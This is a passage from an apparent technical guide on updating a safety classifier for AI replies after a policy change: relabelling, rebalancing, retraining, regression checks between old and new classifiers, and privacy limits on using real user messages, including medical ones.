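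To find the affected examples, the company can have a judge model label the whole training set under both the old and new policies, then have people read every example whose label changed. A change in an example about insulin would suggest that the new wording is too broad. The company should also update every translation and paraphrase of each relabelled example, which is much easier if it has recorded where each text came from. If 60 of the 500 violating examples become allowed, the set has 440 violating examples and 560 allowed ones, so the company needs 120 new violations to restore the balance.

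Training the original model again on the complete revised set is safer than continuing to train the old classifier on the new examples alone, which can make it lose earlier abilities. The retrained classifier also needs a new threshold because its scores may have shifted.

To check that the change hasn't broken earlier behaviour, the company can run the old and new classifiers on human-labelled replies that the change shouldn't affect. It should count the replies that only one classifier gets right, because overall accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose that among 400 such replies, the new classifier gets 14 wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points. But if the two classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the company should read the 14 replies before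 switching. It also has to update the labels in its test set, or decisions that correctly follow the new policy will be counted as errors.

### Privacy limits on using real messages

Real messages are the best source of corrections, but users may not have agreed to let staff read them or let a company train on them. Markov and colleagues masked personal details before choosing messages to label, and privacy and legal reasons prevented them from publishing their test set of real traffic. For its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic collected harmless texts from contractors instead of using customers' conversations.

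Businesses that buy AI services often want stricter limits on how the vendor uses their conversations. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a service that Anthropic opened to eligible business customers in November 2026. Conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic uses them only for automated monitoring, not for training or human review. When the system flags something, the customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back. Under such terms, the vendor can't label those messages or add them to a training set, so it depends on customers to describe the errors they find.

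This problem is harder for the health company because its messages contain medical details. Masking names may not be enough, since a rare disease and a small town can together identify a person. Sending messages to an outside model for labelling also discloses them to another company.

Generated examples can partly solve this problem. An authorised employee can read the missed reply and write down only the general fault, such as "approves the user's decision to skip a dose". The generator then produces new examples from that description, without access to the original message. The new examples lose the user's exact wording, which may have contributed to the error, so the company could ask some users for permission to keep their messages as a private test set.
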